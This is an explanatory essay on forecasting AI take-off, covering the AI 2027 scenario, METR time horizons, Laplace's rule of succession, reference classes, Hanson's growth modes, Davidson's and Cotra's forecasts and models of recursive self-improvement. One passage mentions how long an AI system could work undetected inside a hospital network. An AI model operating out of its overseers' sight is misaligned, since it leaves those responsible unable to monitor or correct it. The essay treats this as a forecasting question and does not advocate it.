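Some of AI 2027's early predictions could not have helped tell the two futures apart. For example, the story describes a company that trains its AI to follow a written specification, which Lifland and Kokotajlo note was already true when they published. Other early details were wrong, but this did not affect the main argument. The story put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo later estimated that the top American companies were within two months of each other.

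In the scenario, AI automates coding, then speeds up the research that produces better AI, and reaches superintelligence within a year. This feedback is the most important step, and it has not happened yet. A forecaster could be right or wrong about it regardless of how well she predicted the products released in 2025.

A good record on earlier scenarios is some evidence of skill. In August 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a rougher scenario in which he correctly predicted AI systems reasoning step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. His co-authors call it surprisingly successful, though they admit it got many things wrong. But it ended before any take-off, so it tested only his judgement of steady progress.

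Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that they will know by the end of 2026 whether take-off will begin in 2027. Another year's data might not narrow the range. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project wrote that it would probably become a little more confident about the date if progress looked fast, but might become less confident if progress looked slow, because the remaining probability is spread over many later years.

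### When the indicators run out

Forecasters have used METR's time horizon more than any other indicator, and it has risen faster than the official scenarios assumed. Hobbs and colleagues gave each of their four scenarios a curve for software tasks. They report the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 217 minutes at a 50% success rate in one passage and 137 in another. Even starting from the higher figure, the "stalls" curve levels off at about seven hours, and the "continues" and "accelerates" curves reach only six or seven hours by February 2026. The Government Office for Science puts the actual horizon that month at about 12 hours.

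The result was already above all four curves in the month the OECD published its paper. A planner who had weighted the curves should have redrawn them before adjusting the weights. Progress could still stall at the higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues describe their projections as illustrative. But today's level changes every few months, so a scenario that assumes "a plateau at today's level" needs to state the date it refers to.

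METR considers this indicator unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours. The OECD's "continues" scenario has AI doing month-long tasks by 2030, and a month of full-time work is about 170 hours. A reading of "at least 16 hours" is about equally likely whether the true figure is 20 hours or 200, so it can't help a planner tell which is true.

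Even within its range, the time horizon measures only one kind of work. The Government Office for Science cautions that it covers specific tasks, which AI systems complete only some of the time, and doesn't imply that they can work as independently on other tasks. A hospital's managers would care more about how long an AI system can work undetected inside a real network, and that ability might improve at a different rate.

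A more direct indicator of take-off would be how much AI speeds up AI research. Most of the evidence on this comes from the developers. Anthropic, for example, reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and said its own models had made the ratings. The company can see work that outsiders can't, but it also chooses the definition of "led" and has a commercial interest in the result. The share of work led by AI also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If people still have to do the slowest steps, AI could lead most of the tasks while the pace of research barely changed.

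The AI Futures Project no longer relies on a single trend. In its July update, each author assigns weights to three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, and the model combines them into a forecast. The forecast is conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner who expects governments or companies to slow AI down would have to add her own estimates of how likely a slowdown is and how much it would delay the dates.

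## What can a few precedents and models say about AI take-off?

AI has never gone through a take-off, so nobody can count how often one happens. A forecaster can look for past events that resemble it, or build a model of how AI might speed up its own development. Both approaches produce numbers that depend mostly on the forecaster's assumptions.

### Estimating from almost no cases

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. The share of past days with a sunrise is 100%, but three sunrises hardly justify certainty. Laplace's answer, the rule of succession, is

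chance next time = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2),

where n is the number of past cases and s is the number in which the event happened. It works as if she had already seen one success and one failure. An event that was absent from all three comparable cases gets 1/5, or 20%.

The rule assumes that the event has the same unknown probability in every case, and that before the first case every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. A forecaster can replace that second assumption with a more general starting point, called a Beta prior. It has two settings, a and b, which act like successes and failures seen in advance:

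chance next time = (a + s) ÷ (a + b + n).

Laplace's rule sets a and b to 1. The statistician Harold Jeffreys set both to 1/2, which puts more of the prior probability near 0 and 1. Someone who thought the event had a 1% chance in the first case could set a to 1 and b to 99.

| Prior | Before any cases | After three cases without the event | If it had happened in one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
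| Uniform (Laplace) | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 1 in 100 at the first trial | 1% | 0.97% | 1.9% |

The evidence in each column is the same for all three priors, so the differences within a column come from the priors. After 1,000 cases without the event, the first and third forecasters would both give a probability of about 0.1%, but nobody has 1,000 comparable cases for AI.

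The result also depends on what counts as a case. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's rule to AGI by treating each year of AI research since 1956 as a failed attempt. After 64 failures, the chance of success within the next 16 years was

1 – (65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81) = 1 – 65/81 ≈ 20%.

He rejected this figure because the same prior would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year chance falls to 83% if each attempt lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

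### Which past cases are comparable?

A forecaster could compare AI take-off with the Industrial Revolution, with sudden jumps in the performance of a technology, or with ambitious research projects. As with an oil embargo, each comparison gives a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they usually treat it as a fault in the frequency view of probability. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that other accounts of probability, including those based on degrees of belief, have their own versions of it. So even a forecaster who calls her probability a personal opinion has to decide which cases count as evidence if she wants to base that opinion on evidence.

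*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. The tools can therefore help a bank assessing thousands of borrowers more than someone forecasting AI take-off, which is a single case.

### Two accelerations in two million years

The economist Robin Hanson looked for precedents in the history of the whole economy. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as three periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before.

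| Growth mode | World output doubles every | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

World output was actually doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. In his model, the industrial transition is very gradual and was still under way at the time.

Growth became about 246 times as fast in the first transition and 144 times as fast in the second. If another transition brought a similar change, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That range is narrow, but it rests on only two events and one choice of equation. Hanson also fitted a model with four growth modes, which matched the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%). The speed-ups in that model imply a new doubling time between about two and a half weeks and four years.

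The timing is even less certain. In Hanson's preferred model, if the industrial mode ended after as much growth as the earlier ones, the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. Measuring that growth differently gives 2067 or 2075. When he refitted the model to data only up to 1900, it estimated the new growth rate well but put the industrial transition 40 years too late. In May 2000 he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century, but by December he wrote only that the history "weakly suggests" one.

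Laplace's rule gives very different results for his two transitions depending on whether we count centuries or doublings of world output. Two million years contain 20,000 centuries, so the chance of a transition in the next century is 3 ÷ 20,002, or about 0.015%. But world output has doubled only about 26 times in that period, so the chance of a transition during the next doubling is 3 ÷ 28, or about 11%. At today's growth rate, output would double roughly seven times in a century, which puts the chance of a transition in the next century at about 51%. Counting doublings seems more sensible, because a large economy has more people and resources to discover a faster way of growing, but that is a causal argument that the two transitions can't establish.

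Economists don't agree that there were two transitions, either. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) rises by steady amounts instead of steady percentages, and that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report further evidence for this pattern, including from professional forecasts. A forecaster who used these three changes as her reference class would have more precedents than Hanson, and they would suggest a far milder change than an economy that doubles every fortnight.

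She would also have to explain why AI belongs with farming and industry. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson notes that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and that no particular technology affected it much. Computers spread through the economy in those years. If the reference class is "major new technologies", nearly all its members changed the growth rate very little.

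### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for technologies that had improved abruptly, to judge whether AI might do the same. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, and called it large if it was at least 100 years. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends from 21 case studies. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events that had clearly produced a large jump.

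| What counts | Share of trends or technologies |
|---|---|
| A jump of at least 10 years' progress | 20 of 38, or 53% |
| A jump of at least 100 years' progress | 15 of 38, or 39% |
| A jump of at least 100 years that clearly broke the trend | 32% |

The researchers picked trends that they thought might contain a jump, and AI Impacts says the results give only a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at a separate list of 50 technologies and found "big" jumps in 12 (24%). Its author supposed that a third of those would pass the strictest test in the table, which would make the share 8%.

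These shares also cover a technology's whole history. If a trend has run for 200 years and jumped once, the chance of a jump in a particular decade is about 5%, so 32% would be far too high an estimate for the next ten years.

The survey's definition doesn't fit take-off very well. If the efficiency of AI algorithms tripled every year, a jump of ten years' progress would multiply it by 59,049, and a jump of 100 years' progress would multiply it by 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47. A take-off that squeezed five years of progress into one would transform AI research but would not count as a jump in the table. Since the survey, AI has improved very fast, but on most general measures it has followed steep trends without breaks of that size. This is weak evidence about take-off, because progress could speed up severalfold without producing such a break.

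### Davidson's weighted reference classes

Davidson handled the reference class problem by using several classes. He was forecasting AGI, which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and at no greater cost. A take-off would begin roughly when AGI arrives, so his figures don't cover how fast AI would improve afterwards.

He kept the Beta prior but replaced Laplace's 50% with a much lower chance of success in the first year of research. If the first-year chance is 1/N and the parameter a is 1, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1/(N + n). He used each reference class to suggest a value or a limit for the first-year chance. The last column shows the result of his formula for the 16 years from 2020.

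| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4–12% |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

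Davidson thought the first class was the most informative and the last the least, although the last had the best data. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and settled on about 1/300 without using a formula to combine them. He then repeated the calculation with researchers' working years or computing power as the trials instead of calendar years. His central estimates were 4% using calendar years, 8% using researchers' working years and 15% using computing power. He gave each method a weight of 30% and put the other 10% on AGI being impossible, and said he chose these weights by intuition. The combined estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

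A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the method, objects that a "first trial" has no sensible probability and calls the approach useless. The objection is fair if people have to imagine the chance of inventing AGI in 1956. But a first-year chance of 1/300 also implies an even chance of success within 299 years of research, which people can argue about more easily, for instance by comparing it with how long other sciences took to reach their main goals.

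A more serious limitation is that Davidson's method uses only the fact that AGI hasn't arrived, and deliberately ignores how close researchers seem to be. Six more years without AGI lower his central yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370. Since 2021, AI systems have begun completing software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, but the method counts each year only as another failure. In 2021 Davidson thought that his near-term figures were probably too high, because the AI of the time was so far from AGI. The evidence that the method leaves out now suggests that they are too low. His central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%, whereas the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave 80%, using a different definition.

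Davidson offered the 8% as a prior for people to update on other evidence. Anyone who quotes it today as a forecast leaves out that update.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, weighted models instead of past events. In her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, she asked how much computation was needed to train an AI that could transform the economy. She then estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for it, given falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms.

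Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so she used comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation that a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations. Another was all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41. The others were estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain, or one with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

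| Anchor | Cotra's weight in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Brain-sized network that learns from quick feedback | 20% |
| The same, with feedback after a moderate delay | 30% |
| The same, with feedback after a long delay | 15% |
| Genome | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% |
| One human lifetime | 5% |
| None of these | 10% |

The last row is a catch-all, which few published AI forecasts include. Cotra set the weights by her own judgement, and they mattered a great deal because the anchors differ widely. Her median date was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think it more likely that training on quick feedback would be enough.

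Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023), researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the main forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive. They judged Cotra's the most compelling forecast based on a model and Davidson's the best based on precedents. Cotra's median was around mid-century, while Davidson gave only a 20% chance by 2100. A planner who wanted to use both would have had to choose the weights herself.

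### Models of the feedback loop

Newer models deal more directly with take-off, specifically whether AI progress would accelerate if AI improved AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the conditions of a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more staff or computing power. They argue that fully automated research would not necessarily be enough, contrary to the old assumption, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

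Their condition is easiest to see on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Suppose AI improves by one point and this makes research more productive. The extra research makes algorithms more efficient, which raises AI's capability again. If that second gain is larger than one point, each turn of the loop is stronger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues write the requirement as

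return to research × gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1.

The 6.5 is the number of index points AI gains each time algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. It is estimated at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The remaining factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

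To estimate its current value, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when any benefit was doubtful, so the gain per point is

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9%. On these figures AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. The staff would have needed to be nearly 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is too high, though they expect the gain per point to keep rising. The staff were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the one that supplied the 16 points.

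The conclusion depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows what their formula gives for four of these estimates, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
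| 10 times | 7% |

With the last estimate, the reported 9% would already be enough, though that doesn't mean a take-off has begun. The requirement rises again if research inputs have also grown faster than threefold, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. But published estimates of a single input differ enough to put AI either above or below the requirement.

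Meeting the condition wouldn't guarantee a long take-off. AI might greatly improve the parts of training that are easy to test, until progress depended on the parts it couldn't help with. It might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Shortages of computing power or data could also weaken the loop.

The condition also doesn't show how quickly a take-off would go. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* includes the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. In an invented example, each turn of the loop makes research 20% faster. After a year, research would be about twice as fast if each turn took three months (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07), but only 20% faster if a turn took the whole year.

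### What probabilities do they give?

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published a take-off model by Davidson and Tom Houlden in 2025. The model assumes that AI has already automated AI research and that computing power stays fixed. The result depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how far software can improve before reaching a limit. Davidson and Houlden chose a wide range for each of these by judgement, drew values from the ranges, and reported how often progress accelerated sharply.

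The AI Futures Project's late-2025 model puts more emphasis on research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. Once AI has automated coding, the speed of take-off depends largely on how quickly its research taste improves. The project can measure taste much less directly than coding.

Cunningham and colleagues give no probability of their own but quote two others. One comes from METR's 2025 pilot study of "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), which was run with experts and superforecasters. The other comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

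| Forecast by | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | More than 3 years of AI progress in under a year, once AI has automated AI research | About 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden | More than 10 years of progress in under a year, on the same condition | About 20% |
| Experts in METR's study | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters in METR's study | The same | 8% |
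| Clark | By the end of 2028, an AI that could build its own successor without people | 60% |

These figures are estimates of different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Someone could accept both Clark's 60% and the superforecasters' 8%, because an AI might be able to build its successor without tripling the pace of progress. The two figures from Davidson and Houlden are conditional on automation, whenever it happens. A planner who gives automation a 50% chance by 2035 should therefore put the chance of their milder acceleration starting by then at only 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

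### Why five models are not five witnesses

Take-off models aren't very independent of one another, so the average of five models has less support than the average of five independent estimates would. Several use the same kind of equation for how research produces new ideas, and take their data from Epoch. Davidson worked on the Forethought model and on an earlier paper whose methods Cunningham and colleagues build on. If Epoch has overestimated how fast algorithms improve, every model that uses its estimate will be wrong in the same direction.

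Statisticians can express this as an effective number of estimates. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of each pair have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n – 1)r)

independent estimates. With five models and a correlation of 0.7, this is 5 ÷ 3.8, or about 1.3. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps. A hundred would be worth about 1.4, and no number could exceed 1/0.7, or 1.43. Two equally reliable estimates with unrelated errors would be worth 2.

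The 0.7 is only an illustration. Measuring the correlation would require a record of the models' errors on many past take-offs. The formula also assumes that errors would average out to zero over many models, so it leaves out any mistake that every team makes. A planner can at least list each model's data, equations and authors, and count models that share most of them as roughly one. She should also value a cruder estimate that rests on different evidence, such as a base rate from economic history, more than a sixth version of the same model.

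### What a planner can defend

Suppose a ministry planning for job losses wants to estimate the probability that a take-off will begin by 2035. Its planner uses three methods and makes a separate estimate for each of two policies. The figures are invented.

| Basis | No new limits on AI development | Governments limit large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Past changes in economic growth | 3% | 2% |
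| Past research projects | 10% | 5% |
| A take-off model | 35% | 12% |

She can defend this table more easily than a single figure of 13%. Critics can challenge the assumption behind each row, and she can explain why she used that reference class or model and left others out. The range also shows which decisions depend on the dispute. With no new limits, all three methods support a measure that is worth taking if the probability is above 2%, but only the take-off model supports one that needs a probability of 20%.

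The separate columns are necessary because, as with world emissions, policy changes the path she is forecasting, and even local opposition can affect it. Cunningham and colleagues report that American developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. If a model assumes uninterrupted growth in computing power, its probability applies only if such obstacles stay small.

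She should also say which findings would change her estimate. The gain in research effort per index point is a good candidate, since AI companies could measure and publish it. A match between real events and the early steps of a scenario such as AI 2027 is a weaker candidate.

### Should anyone publish such numbers?

Sceptics can point to a 1960 paper in *Science*, in which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to the history of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Hanson, who cites the paper, says that forecasts of this kind soon became infamous as warnings against taking a model too literally. When he fitted the same type of curve to world output, it reached infinity in 2004.

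Opponents of publishing take-off probabilities argue that the evidence barely affects the figures. The result depends mostly on which prior, reference class or growth equation the forecaster chooses, and readers then remember the number without that choice. Davidson warned that different people using his method would get different results, but "8% by 2036" is much easier to repeat than his range of 1% to 18%. High figures could also persuade companies and governments that they are in a race, which might bring a take-off closer.

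This is a strong argument against publishing a single figure without the assumptions behind it, but a weaker one against publishing the whole calculation. Critics could reject von Foerster's forecast because he had stated his equation and a date. If he had written only that population growth might become "explosive", they would have had much less to refute. Even if forecasters withhold numbers, a ministry that spends nothing on preparations is still treating the chance as too low to matter.

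The sceptics are right about decisions that depend on small differences in probability, because a planner cannot use the precedents or the models to determine whether the chance of a take-off by 2035 is 10% or 15%. But she can use them to reject 0.01%, which would require confidence that every model of the feedback loop is wrong, and 99%, which would require confidence that no bottleneck or government will get in the way.
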